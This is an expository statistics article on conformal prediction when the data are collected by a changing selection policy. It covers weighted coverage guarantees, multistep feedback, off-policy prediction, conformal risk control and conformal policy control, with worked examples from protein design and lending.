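The weight in the second row comes from swapping the new compound with the one that measured 1. If the new compound measured 2, the data before the last compound would have been 5 for A and 4 and 2 for B. The laboratory would have favoured A, so the weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the new compound measured 7, B would have stayed ahead, and the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the same as the ordinary weight. A single swap can reverse the policy when there are three old cases, but it rarely would with three thousand, so the two kinds of weight would then nearly agree.

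Fannjiang and colleagues prove that full conformal prediction with the correct weights has coverage of at least 1 − α for any number of cases. The policy can depend on the data in any way, provided that the order of the data doesn't affect it and that no possible data set leads it to inputs that had zero probability under the old policy. The model can be of any kind, provided that the order of the data doesn't affect it either. As with ordinary weights, coverage has no general upper limit, because a few heavy cases can make the weighted total jump far past 1 − α. A version that chooses at random between the two scores on either side of the jump has coverage of exactly 1 − α.

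Applying the theorem requires more knowledge than ordinary weighting does, because the user must know what the system would have done with data it never saw. An engineer who wrote the selection rule can find out by rerunning it on that data, but someone who only watched the system choose its inputs cannot. Constant factors also no longer cancel. If the policy picks x with probability proportional to exp(λ × prediction), the sum of these terms is different for each swapped data set, and the user must compute each sum.

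It also takes a lot of computation. Each candidate answer needs n + 1 fitted models, one for each case left out. With 384 old cases and a grid of 111 candidate answers, one prediction set takes 385 × 111 = 42,735 fits. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, needs only 385 because its predictions are linear in the answers it was trained on. Each prediction has the form a + b × y in the candidate answer y, so once the software has a and b for each left-out case, it can fill in any y without refitting. Gaussian process regression allows the same shortcut.

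Splitting the data removes the problem, because the policy then depends only on the training part and the ordinary weights are exactly right. The usual drawback is that the model learns from fewer cases.

### Designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on the 8,192 fluorescent protein variants. They trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random variants, then drew one designed protein, with λ again setting how strongly the draw favoured high predictions. They repeated this 2,000 times for each setting, with a target coverage of 90%. For blue fluorescence, the highest coverage was 92.4%, with 96 training variants and λ = 6, so the sets were hardly wider than necessary.

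With λ at 4 or more, a considerable share of the designs reached a fitness of about 1.5, whereas most randomly chosen variants have a fitness below 0.5. But the intervals could still be very wide. At λ = 6 with 96 or 192 training variants, many spanned the entire range of fitness in the data, so they were correct but gave the engineer no information about the design.

The researchers also ran full conformal prediction with ordinary weights, which has no coverage guarantee here. It often produced wider sets than the correct weights did, with coverage above 90%. The difference grew with less training data, larger λ, more complex features and a weaker ridge penalty, all of which make the policy more sensitive to a single case. Ordinary weights took less computation and were cautious in these data, but the theory doesn't ensure that they will be cautious elsewhere.

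A second experiment used the split method on the shell of a virus modified to deliver gene therapies. Fitness here meant how well a variant packages its genetic material. The data held about 8.5 million labelled sequences, so the researchers could set aside a million and train a neural network on the rest. In each of 500 trials, they calibrated on 10,000 of the sequences they had set aside. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no prediction sets were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7.

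Infinite sets always contain the truth, so they raise average coverage. If 17% of sets are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, the finite sets cover only about 88%. A larger calibration set would make infinite sets rarer, but slowly. The 10,000 calibration weights have an expected total of 10,000. At that total, a design can get an infinite set only if it is more than about 1,100 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one. Ten times the data would raise that limit to about 11,000.

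Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the sets to choose λ, by weighing predicted fitness against width. For red fluorescence, values of λ above 2 made an interval less likely to lie wholly above the fitness of one of the parent proteins, even though predicted fitness kept rising. However, the guarantee doesn't apply to a λ chosen this way.

### Fewer refits

*JAWS-X* (Prinster, Saria and Liu, 2023) offers a compromise between refitting thousands of models and giving up part of the data. It builds on the jackknife+, which, for each training case, fits a model without that case and uses the model's error on it. An earlier version, *JAWS* (2022), added ordinary likelihood-ratio weights, and *JAWS-X* changes the weights to allow for feedback. It weights case j by the product of two ratios, one for x_j and one for the new input, both under the policy that the data without case j would have produced.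 These weights don't depend on a candidate answer, so the method needs no grid and can use the same n models for every test input. The paper's experiments, with 192 training cases and 200 test inputs, therefore need 192 fits. With a grid of 111 answers, the full method would need more than four million, unless the model allowed a shortcut.

The guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α, so a user who aims for 90% coverage is guaranteed only 80%. In practice, the method still met the 90% target on the fluorescence data for λ from 0 to 3, with both neural networks and random forests. Weighted split conformal prediction did too, but its intervals were generally wider and its designs had lower predicted fitness, because its model was trained on fewer proteins. Another variant leaves out whole groups of cases instead of single ones. Its coverage stayed above 90% with as few as four fitted models, and its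 intervals were about as narrow, although its guarantee is lower by a further term. Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023), in *Efficient Approximate Predictive Inference Under Feedback Covariate Shift with Influence Functions*, avoid refitting entirely by approximating how the fitted model would change without a given case.

All these guarantees assume exact weights. In a trial on the airfoil data, the researchers had to estimate the density of the training inputs, but coverage stayed above 90%.

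### Logged decisions

In many systems, the policy chooses an action after the input arrives, as when it picks a treatment for each patient. The log records an input x, an action a and an outcome y for each case, and the goal is to predict outcomes under a new policy. Here the distribution of y given x changes, because the new policy treats patients with the same x differently than the old one did. The distribution of y given both x and a has to stay fixed.

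If the action is chosen before the prediction set is needed, the input can be the pair (x, a). The problem is then ordinary covariate shift with weight π_new(a | x)/π_old(a | x), where π(a | x) is the probability that a policy chooses action a given x. A policy that always gives one treatment is a special case. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) covers methods of this kind.

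A hospital may also want to know the range of outcomes for a patient before a partly random policy picks the treatment. Taufiq and colleagues weight each case by the probability of its outcome given x under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old policy. They get these probabilities by averaging over the possible actions. Suppose patients of one type recover 80% of the time with drug A and 50% with drug B. The old policy gave A to half of them, and the new one gives A to 90%. The chance of recovery rises from 65% to 77%, so a recovered patient has weight 0.77/0.65 ≈ 1.18, and a patient who didn't recover has weight 0.23/0.35 ≈ 0.66.

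Computing these weights requires estimating how likely each outcome is after each action, which is close to what the user wanted to find out. Taufiq and colleagues argue that conformal prediction still improves on using that estimate directly. In simulations with four actions and a 90% target, uncorrected coverage fell to 85% under the largest policy change. Intervals taken directly from the estimated outcome model covered 87%, and their weighted method covered 91%. A method that reweighted the overall distribution of outcomes covered 94%, but its intervals were more than four times as long because they ignored x. An uncorrected policy change can also make sets too cautious. On data about recommended websites, uncorrected coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the policies moved apart, while the weighted sets stayed between 89% and 91%.

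*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids the outcome model. It draws an action for every logged case from an artificial policy, with probabilities proportional to π_new/π_old, and keeps the cases where the draw matches the action taken. Suppose the old policy gave A to 80% of patients and B to the rest, and the new one gives each to 50%. The artificial policy then picks A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The cases kept are 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the log with A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% with B, which matches the new policy's even split. Drawing from the new policy itself would give every case the same 0.5 chance of a match, so the cases kept would still be 80% A.

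The method discards 68% of the log here. The share it keeps varies with x, so each remaining case needs a weight of one over its chance of a match. Those weights depend only on the two policies. The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size if the operator recorded the old policy's probabilities, as in a randomised trial, but only in the limit of large samples if the operator has to estimate them. In a simulation with 500 calibration cases, the approach that relies on an outcome model lost coverage when that model was wrong, and this method did not. This method is the safer choice for a system that logs its own action probabilities.

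Both guarantees average over possible logs, so coverage may fall below the target for the log a user actually has. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) aim for coverage that reaches the target for most logs.

### When outcomes change too

Suppose a loan officer sees applicants with identical files. Half are reliable and default 5% of the time, and the other half default 25% of the time. The officer can tell them apart in an interview that leaves no record, and lends to 90% of the reliable applicants and 10% of the others. The default rate among borrowers is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If the bank then lends to every applicant, the default rate rises to 15%.

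Weights cannot correct this. The files are the same, so every logged loan in the group has the same weight, and the weighted default rate is still 7%. A prediction set for this group that contains only "repays" seems to have 93% coverage but has 85%. In general, coverage falls below its guarantee by at most the average total variation distance between the assumed and actual distributions of outcomes, which is 8 percentage points here. That distance can't be estimated from the log, because the log contains no outcomes for the people the officer turned away. Zhang and colleagues rule this situation out by assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome. A system that picks its actions at random, with probabilities based only on recorded inputs, satisfies this assumption by design.

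Randomising also solves part of the problem with the bank that lowered its cut-off from 600 to 580. If a loan itself raises the risk of default, then the loan is the action, and logged loans to people with scores of 580 to 600 would show its effect. If the bank never lent below 600, it has no such loans, so no weights exist. Approving a few of these applicants at random would have provided the loans needed to compute the weights.

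But randomised actions don't help if people respond to the policy itself and not only to the action they receive. Once applicants learn the new cut-off, some may rearrange their finances to reach it, and a loan to someone with a score of 590 may no longer carry the same risk. Drivers who follow a route recommendation have a different journey if thousands of others get the same one. In both cases the outcome given the input and the action depends on the policy, so even a well-randomised log from the old policy doesn't reflect outcomes under the new one.

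## Correcting for many rounds of policy change

A laboratory usually changes its policy more than once, because after each round it adds the new result to its data and refits the model. One-step weights are no longer enough, because they assume all the old cases are independent draws from a single distribution.

Conformal prediction can in principle handle data from many rounds of policy change. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster and colleagues prove a coverage theorem for any n + 1 cases that have a joint density, however strongly the cases depend on one another.

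### The theorem

The method is weighted conformal prediction with a more general weight. Each case's weight is the probability that it came last, given the unordered collection of all n + 1 cases. This probability is the sum of f over the orderings that end with that case, divided by the sum of f over all orderings, as in the original coverage proof. The weights then determine the threshold as they do for a single policy change. The resulting set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α.

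The proof is the same as for one-step weights, except that it doesn't need the assumption about how f factors. The fitting method ignores the order of the cases, so the collection determines all n + 1 scores. Given the collection, the only randomness is in which score belongs to the test case, and each weight is the probability that its score does. The test score is therefore at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α for every collection, and so also on average over collections.

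Prinster and colleagues say that a close reader could have found this result in the 2019 work on covariate shift by Tibshirani and colleagues, who stated their own result only for weighted exchangeable data. For discrete data, f is a probability instead of a density.

### Six orderings of three compounds

Suppose a laboratory has measured two compounds from family A, with results 5 and 1, and one from family B, with result 4. We know these results but not the order in which the compounds were measured. If the data are exchangeable, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6. Each compound comes last in two of them, so each has weight 1/3.

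Now suppose the laboratory tossed a coin to choose the first family, then took each later compound from the family with the largest measurement so far with probability 0.9, and from the other family with probability 0.1. The table gives the probability of the laboratory's choices under this policy in each order. The probability of the measurements is the same in all six orders, so it doesn't affect the weights.

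| Order | If exchangeable | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A5, A1, B4 | 1/6 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| A1, A5, B4 | 1/6 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| A5, B4, A1 | 1/6 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| B4, A5, A1 | 1/6 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| A1, B4, A5 | 1/6 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 |
| B4, A1, A5 | 1/6 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.19. The two orders that end with B4 contribute 0.09, so B4 has weight 9/19, or about 47%. A1 has the same weight. A5 has only 1/19, or about 5%, because if it had come last, family B would have been leading beforehand and the laboratory would probably have picked another compound from B.

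These weights change how often a rule fails. With exchangeable data, a rule that misses the true answer only when the last case has the largest of the three scores fails one time in three. Under the policy, it fails one time in 19 if A5 has the largest score, but nine times in 19 if A1 or B4 does.

As with a single round of feedback, each candidate answer needs its own weights. If B4 is the new compound, changing its candidate answer from 4 to 6 raises B4's weight to 9/11.

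### What "any distribution" means

Three cases can be ordered in six ways, eleven in about 40 million, and twenty-one in about 5 × 10¹⁹. The general method may need a value of f for each ordering, and the user has to know f. Exchangeability solves both problems because f then cancels. Prinster and colleagues conclude that a valid set exists even without exchangeability, which is a condition only for computing it.

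This conclusion fits the description of the ordinary method in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026). There, exchangeability is a hypothesis about all n + 1 cases, and the method tests it once for each candidate answer. The method rejects a candidate if it would make the data look too unlike an exchangeable sample. The general theorem amounts to the same test with a different hypothesis, that each ordering has the probability f gives it.

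A valid prediction set can be too large to be useful. If each input includes the date of its measurement, for example, the dates reveal the order of the data. Only one ordering then has positive probability, and the test case has a weight of 1. All the weight is at infinity, so the set contains every possible answer. The same happens in a single round of feedback when the policy picks an input that the initial sampling could never have produced. The ordinary likelihood ratio would require dividing by zero there, whereas the general weights still give a valid set.

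The larger worry is how much the user has to know. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, criticises papers that cite shift-robust conformal methods as if these needed no further assumptions. Even the least demanding method she knows of, by Gibbs and colleagues, requires the user to choose a class of shifts to guard against. She writes that there is no "knowledge-free" way around violations of the usual assumptions. Her point also applies to this theorem, though she was not writing about it. The general version of conformal prediction requires the user to know exactly how much information the order of the data carries, which is usually harder than knowing that it carries none, as the ordinary version requires.

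Prinster and colleagues accept much of this. They call it the "epistemic challenge" and point out that people turn to conformal prediction because they don't know f. They reply that the part of f that matters is known for some systems. Barber and Tibshirani (2025) make the same point in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, where the user needs only the ratio of f between one ordering and another, so any factor common to all orderings cancels. When a system picks its own inputs, only its own selection probabilities remain. Prinster and colleagues write in *Conformal Policy Control* that an agent doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but knows how each of its policies would distribute its actions. A footnote adds the condition that the environment is stationary.

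This reply works for the laboratory, whose policy doesn't change how compounds bind, but not for the bank, whose applicants rearrange their finances when the cut-off moves. Their response then differs between orderings of the data, so it no longer cancels out. As with a single round of feedback, even the laboratory has to know what it would have done with data it never saw, such as the same results in a different order.

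### Several rounds of selection

Prinster and colleagues call the laboratory's situation multistep feedback covariate shift. The first n cases are independent draws from one distribution. After that, the distribution of each new input may depend in any way on all the data so far, while the distribution of the answer given the input never changes. By the chain rule of probability,

f = (product over all cases of the probability of picking x given the cases before it) × (product over all cases of the density of y given x)

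The second product has the same factors in every order, so it cancels from the weights. That leaves the first product, which contains only selection probabilities. The answers therefore affect the weights only by influencing what the policy picks.

The number of orderings also shrinks if the initial n inputs are a random sample and the policy ignores the order of the data it learns from. The order of the earliest n cases then doesn't matter, so the software only has to consider which case came last, which came second to last, and so on back to the first round of selection. After t rounds, that leaves (n + 1) × (n + 2) × … × (n + t) possibilities. With 32 initial cases and five rounds, there are about 52 million instead of 37!, which is more than 10⁴³. After ten rounds there are about 5 × 10¹⁵, which is again too many to check.

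The proposed approximation keeps the selection probabilities for the d most recent rounds and drops the earlier ones. For d = 2 in the fifth round, the software has to evaluate 36 × 37 = 1,332 possibilities. Setting d = 1 gives the one-step weights.

The steps before this approximation preserve the guarantee exactly, provided that the selection probabilities are right and the answers behave as assumed, but dropping factors does not. In the three-compound example, d = 2 is exact because the only factor it drops is the coin toss, which is 0.5 in every order. With d = 1, the weights are 1/11 for A5, 9/11 for A1 and 1/11 for B4, whereas the true weight of B4 is 9/19, about five times as large. The one-step weights do not account for the fact that a laboratory that started with family A would probably have stayed with it for the second compound, which makes the two orders that end with B4 much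 more likely.

Barber and Tibshirani prove that coverage falls below the target by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true probabilities of which case came last, averaged over possible collections. For these three compounds the distance is 9/19 − 1/11, or about 0.38. But calculating it requires the exact weights, which the approximation was meant to avoid. Barber and Tibshirani list results on robustness to unknown or uncomputable ratios among future work.

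### Proteins over five and ten rounds

The theory doesn't say how large d must be, so Prinster and colleagues ran experiments on the same 8,192 fluorescent proteins that Fannjiang and colleagues had used. In the first experiment, they drew 32 random proteins, added noise to each measurement and fitted a ridge regression. In each of five rounds, the policy picked one protein with probability proportional to exp(8 × predicted fitness), and they measured it, added it to the data and refitted the model. They ran the whole experiment 1,000 times with a 90% coverage target and compared three versions of full conformal prediction, one with d = 2, one with one-step weights and one with no weights.

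The two-step version kept coverage at or above the target in all five rounds for both red and blue fluorescence, while both alternatives fell below the target. Its intervals were wider than those of the one-step method in rounds two to four, when the one-step method lost coverage. The two methods' intervals were about equally wide in rounds one and five, when the one-step method kept its coverage.

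The second experiment used a neural network and split conformal prediction, which fits one model per round instead of one for each possible history. Each of the 500 runs started with 32 training and 32 calibration proteins and lasted ten rounds. Each newly measured protein was added to the training or the calibration data by coin toss. With d = 3 or d = 4, coverage stayed at the target throughout, while the unweighted and one-step methods again failed to keep it there. The results for d = 3 and d = 4 were nearly identical, so a fourth step added little.

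The unweighted and one-step methods tended to lose more coverage as the initial data grew from 16 to 64 proteins in each part. The researchers suggest that more data gives a better model, which can propose more extreme proteins, and the designs did have higher fitness. A stronger preference for high predictions also widened the gap between small and large d.

### Seventy queries

In active learning, a system picks the inputs whose answers should improve its model most. The policy favoured inputs on which a Gaussian process model was most uncertain. The researchers ran it on four standard data sets, ranging from 1,503 airfoil measurements to 60,021 blog posts. They started with 64 training and 16 calibration cases, drawn unevenly to imitate the biased samples that such projects often begin with. The system then made 70 queries, and the researchers repeated the whole process 350 times.

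The comparison included the unweighted method, the one-step method, and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its target after each hit or miss. All three lost coverage. The method with d = 3, which accounts for only three rounds of selection, maintained the target coverage on all four data sets for all 70 queries, and its intervals narrowed as data accumulated.

The adaptive method was at some disadvantage because its guarantee covers the long-run share of correct sets, not the probability that the set for each query is correct. In a shorter run of 25 queries on the airfoil data, making larger adjustments after each miss tended to lower its coverage. The researchers suspect that the calibration set was changing too fast for corrections based on past errors.

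In all these simulations, the software had the exact selection probabilities, and selecting a protein or blog post didn't change it. The theorem's premises therefore held by construction, and the experiments tested the approximation. They are good evidence that a few steps can be enough, but they don't show what coverage to expect when the selection probabilities are uncertain.

### Limiting how far the policy may shift

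Some of this coverage came from infinite intervals, which contain every possible answer. Both the multistep and the one-step split methods sometimes produced them, and in some rounds of the neural-network experiment the upper quartile of the interval widths was infinite.

Sets become infinite when the test case takes up too much of the weight, so Prinster and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the policy can favour any input. They put a cap B on the quantity that determines how likely each input is to be picked, so the policy chooses x with probability proportional to

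min(exp(λ × uncertainty at x), B)

Before each query, the software sets B to the largest value that keeps every possible input's one-step weight below α. Suppose every calibration case has a value of 1 and the target is 90%. Then B/(n + B) must stay below 0.1, so B must be less than n/9. The policy may therefore favour an unfamiliar input over a typical one by a factor of less than 1.8 with 16 calibration cases, or almost 18 with 160.

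The cap removed every infinite interval on the four data sets, and coverage stayed at the target over all 70 queries. It did this even though it limits only the one-step weights, while the intervals used d = 3. The cap also made the model's error fall more slowly at first on some data sets, though on most it ended up about the same. In slides on the work, Prinster and colleagues say the capped system "explores slowly" until it has seen enough data.

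This cap depends on which inputs are in the calibration data, not on the size of the errors on them. A limit chosen to keep measured errors low would need a different guarantee.

### Cheaper weights

Larger values of d soon become impractical. Starting with 16 calibration cases, Prinster and colleagues needed about 1.6 milliseconds to compute the weights for d = 3, two-thirds of a second for d = 5 and 14 seconds for d = 6. Each increase of one in d multiplied the time by about 20, so at that rate d = 10 would take around a month.

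Random sampling is an alternative that doesn't drop any rounds. Barber and Tibshirani prove that the user can replace the sum over all orderings with M orderings drawn at random according to their probabilities, as long as the actual order is included as well. Given the collection, the actual order is a draw from the same distribution, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1, ties aside. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for every M, though a small M makes the sets larger. With a 90% target, the method needs at least nine random orderings to exclude any answer.

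If it is hard to draw orderings with the right probabilities, the user can draw them from a more convenient distribution and correct for the difference with weights, which also keeps the guarantee exact. But if the actual ordering is far more probable than the sampled ones, it gets most of the weight and almost every answer stays in the set.

The version of this method that Barber and Tibshirani work out in detail assumes that the inputs don't depend on past answers, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that follows up its best results. Their general theorem allows such feedback, but applying it requires working out what the policy would have done in every round of every sampled ordering. With 99 orderings and 70 rounds, that means 6,930 policies for each candidate answer. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, had already developed exact tests of this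 kind for adaptive data. They also gave faster ways to draw the orderings and showed how to turn the tests into conformal sets. In their simulations, weighted sampling detected changes at least as well as a method based on Markov chains, and often better when there were few samples.

Barber and Tibshirani also allow fitting methods that depend on the order of the data, such as models that learn from each case as it arrives. However, the software then has to compute a separate score for every ordering.

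### Estimated weights

When the selection probabilities are unknown, Prinster and colleagues suggest rewriting each factor as a ratio to the initial distribution, since ratios are often easier to estimate than densities. For a single shift, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyzes how estimating this ratio affects the method's sampling variance. In one simulated model with 2,000 calibration cases, the variance is 0.736 with exact weights, 0.718 when the estimate uses four times as many new inputs as calibration cases, and 1.113 when it uses only a sixteenth as many. In that model, a moderate sample of new inputs is therefore enough to keep the added variance small.

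Correcting for several rounds is harder because the weight of an ordering is a product of many factors, and their errors multiply. If each factor is 5% too high for one ordering relative to another, the ratio of their weights is 63% too high after ten rounds and about 30 times its true value after 70. Keeping only the last few factors limits this growth, so a small d may be safer when the probabilities are estimates, even if there is enough computing power for a larger one.

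*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) uses a different method for systems that choose an action and see only that action's outcome. The method weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability that the policy gave the action when choosing it, and also uses estimators that combine these weights with a model of the outcomes. Unlike earlier methods for logged decisions, which need a fixed log, it still works as the logging policy changes. A system that records its action probabilities as it acts can compute the weights directly, without reconstructing what it would have done after a different history.

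## Choosing a policy with the calibration data

The methods for one or many rounds of policy change take a policy that someone has already chosen and produce prediction sets suited to it. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues call this the descriptive use of conformal methods. Often, though, a laboratory has a range of policies from cautious to aggressive, and wants the most aggressive one that keeps the failure rate of its experiments within a set limit. Using the calibration data to find that policy is the prescriptive use. It needs its own guarantee, because the policy that the guarantee covers now depends on the data.

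The user may also want to limit something other than missed answers, such as failed experiments or false claims. A loss measures how bad an outcome is, from 0 to some maximum B, and the risk is the expected loss. Here α is the highest risk the user will accept. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, a risk of at most α is the same as coverage of at least 1 − α.

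### How luck picks the policy

Suppose a laboratory accepts a failure rate of 10% and is considering ten new policies, each with a true failure rate of 15%. It tests each policy on 50 cases and counts it as safe if at most five of those cases fail. If no policy passes, the laboratory runs no experiments, so nothing fails.

Each of these ten policies has a 22% chance of passing. If any one of them were the only candidate, the expected failure rate would be 0.22 × 15%, or 3.3%, well within the limit. But the laboratory deploys the boldest policy that passes, and if the tests are independent, at least one of the ten passes 92% of the time, so the expected failure rate is almost 14%.

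Each of the ten estimates is right on average, but the deployed policy is always one whose estimate came out too low, because the others didn't pass. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and it gets worse with more candidates. Testing the chosen policy on fresh cases would expose the problem, but the laboratory would have to run a possibly unsafe policy to collect those cases.

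A system can evaluate every candidate policy on a single log from an old policy by weighting each logged loss by its likelihood ratio. This avoids trying out unsafe policies but doesn't remove the selection bias. It does make the estimates for similar policies correlated, so one of them is less likely to look better than the others by chance.

### Prediction sets that steer the search

*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) was an early attempt at prescriptive use. Bayesian optimization fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, tests the input that looks most promising under the model, and repeats. That input is often far from all the data, where the model is least reliable. The paper's method therefore directs the search towards inputs where a weighted conformal set could still have its stated coverage, roughly those whose own share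 of the weight stays below α. In many of the paper's tests, this considerably improved coverage on the chosen inputs without slowing the optimization.

The approach is circular because the prediction sets steer the search, and the search determines how likely the system is to pick each input. Those probabilities determine the weights, which in turn determine the sets. The system therefore needs a fixed point, a policy that stays the same after one pass through this loop. Because Bayesian optimization finds each input by numerical search, it has no formula for its selection probabilities, so the researchers had to estimate the ratios. They acknowledged that the coverage guarantee they relied on doesn't apply to data collected in earlier rounds of optimization.

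### Conformal risk control

A different line of work starts from a single control setting λ, where higher values are more cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses at λ + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss on the test case by assuming the largest possible value. With 19 calibration scores, α = 0.1 and a loss of 1 for each miss, the number of misses plus one can be at most two, which allows one miss. The threshold is therefore the second largest score, as in split conformal prediction.

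The method also handles losses between 0 and 1. In one experiment, a model marked the pixels of medical images that seemed to show a polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the model missed. Raising λ made the marked region larger. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine that we know the test case's losses too, and let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This setting doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Under exchangeability, the test case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is at most α.
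2. The real rule replaces the test case's loss with B, which can only make the total larger. The setting it chooses is therefore at least as cautious as λ*.
3. If the loss never rises as λ increases, the loss at the chosen setting is no higher than the loss at λ*, so the risk is at most α.

Only the third step needs a loss that never rises as the policy becomes more cautious. Many losses don't behave this way. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains four claims, one of them false, and the loss is the share of claims that are false. A stricter confidence threshold might remove a true claim first, which raises the loss from 1/4 to 1/3.

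The example with ten policies shows what can happen without the third step. With the extra worst-case loss, a policy passes only if at most four of its 50 cases fail, so each policy has an 11% chance of passing. The expected failure rate is still 10.4% with ten candidates and 13.6% with twenty. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar construction, with independent coin flips as the losses at many settings, to prove that the risk can come arbitrarily close to B.

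### When more caution can mean more loss

One repair is to replace each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss never rises with λ, so the guarantee holds again, but the new loss can be far above the real one and lead to needlessly cautious choices. A milder repair uses the average loss instead, choosing the smallest λ for which the average stays within the limit at λ and at every more cautious setting. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind works in the limit of large samples, but they didn't know whether it works for finite samples.

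This second rule amounts to starting from the most cautious setting, moving towards bolder ones, and stopping at the first failure. In the example with ten policies, the search can reach the other nine only if the most cautious one passes, which has a probability of 11%. The expected failure rate is therefore at most 1.7%, however many bolder policies follow.

Stopping at the first failure isn't always enough, though. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three exchangeable cases, two for calibration and one for testing. Here it is with a limit of 0.4 and a maximum loss of 0.6:

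| | Boldest setting | Middle setting | Cautious setting | Safest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Every setting's average loss is within the limit. The rule adds 0.6 for the test case, so the two calibration losses can total at most 0.6. If case 1 is the test case, all settings pass and the rule chooses the boldest, where case 1 has a loss of 0.6. If case 2 is the test case, the boldest setting fails and the rule chooses the middle one, where case 2 has a loss of 0.6. If case 3 is the test case, the search stops at the cautious setting, where case 3 also has a loss of 0.6. The risk is therefore 0.6, although no fixed setting has a risk above 0.4.

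The choice in this example is unstable because replacing one calibration case can move it from one end of the scale almost to the other. Prinster and colleagues prove that the risk under their rule is at most α + Kε, where K is the most that any loss can change per unit of λ, and ε is the average change in the chosen λ when one case is replaced. A user who knows K can aim for a lower risk to offset Kε.

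Angelopoulos (2026) reached a related result at about the same time in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. He compares each case's loss at the setting chosen without that case with its loss at the setting a reference rule would choose from all n + 1 cases. If the first loss is higher by at most g on average, and the reference rule keeps the risk at or below α − g, then the rule actually used keeps the risk at or below α. For losses that never rise with caution, g is zero and the result is the original theorem.

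For other losses, Angelopoulos's general bound allows the risk to exceed the limit by about 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 independent calibration cases and a grid of 101 settings. His estimates for real tasks are much smaller. For an image classifier that declines to answer when unsure, g was about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration images, and the accuracy of its answers was just below the 90% target. For the share of marked pixels that were not part of a polyp, g was about 0.007 points. However, these estimates come from resampling the calibration data, and he leaves a guarantee for them to future work.

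Neither theorem is a special case of the other. Angelopoulos's rule takes the boldest setting that passes, even if a more cautious one fails, so it is never more cautious than the search that stops at the first failure. That search generally needs a weaker kind of stability. Both theorems apply when λ changes the loss on a given case, as a confidence threshold does, but a choice of policy changes which cases occur.

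### Conformal policy control

A compound either can be made or can't, and no setting of the laboratory's software alters that. The software can only alter how often the laboratory tries each compound. Prinster and colleagues therefore put the control setting into the policy itself. Their method needs a reference policy π₀ that is known to be safe and an optimized policy π that promises better results but may be unsafe. A cap β limits how strongly the new policy may favour any action over the reference policy. The controlled policy takes action a in context x with probability proportional to

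min(π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x))

This is the reference policy at the smallest values of β and the optimized policy at the largest. Suppose a laboratory chooses among routine, modified and novel compounds. Experiments fail 45% of the time on novel compounds and 5% on the others.

| Policy | Routine | Modified | Novel | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 9% |
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 15% |
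| β = 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 21% |
| Optimized | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 33% |

If the laboratory accepts a failure rate of 20% and knows all these rates, it will set β to 1.8. Suppose that it has only a log of 1,000 experiments under the reference policy, with 30 failures among 600 routine compounds, 15 among 300 modified ones and 45 among 100 novel ones. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the smallest β and work upwards.
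2. For each β, give every logged case its likelihood-ratio weight for the controlled policy. At β = 1, a novel compound has weight 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and the weighted failures add up to 150.
3. Add an imaginary failure with the largest weight any new case could have. The estimated risk at β = 1 is (150 + 2.5) ÷ (1,000 + 2.5), or 15.2%.
4. Stop when the estimate first exceeds the limit, and keep the last β that passed.

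The search stops at about 1.74. With only 200 logged experiments and the same failure rates, the imaginary failure counts for more, and the search stops at 1.55.

The software deploys the controlled policy by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability β × π₀/π, or always if that value is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1.74 it accepts every routine and modified compound but only a quarter of the novel ones, so it needs about two draws per experiment. This method works even when there are too many actions to list. When β is small, drawing from the reference policy instead can be more efficient.

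The method also avoids the fixed-point problem in the work of Stanton and colleagues. The formula gives the controlled policy for every β, so the software can calculate the weights for each policy before choosing one.

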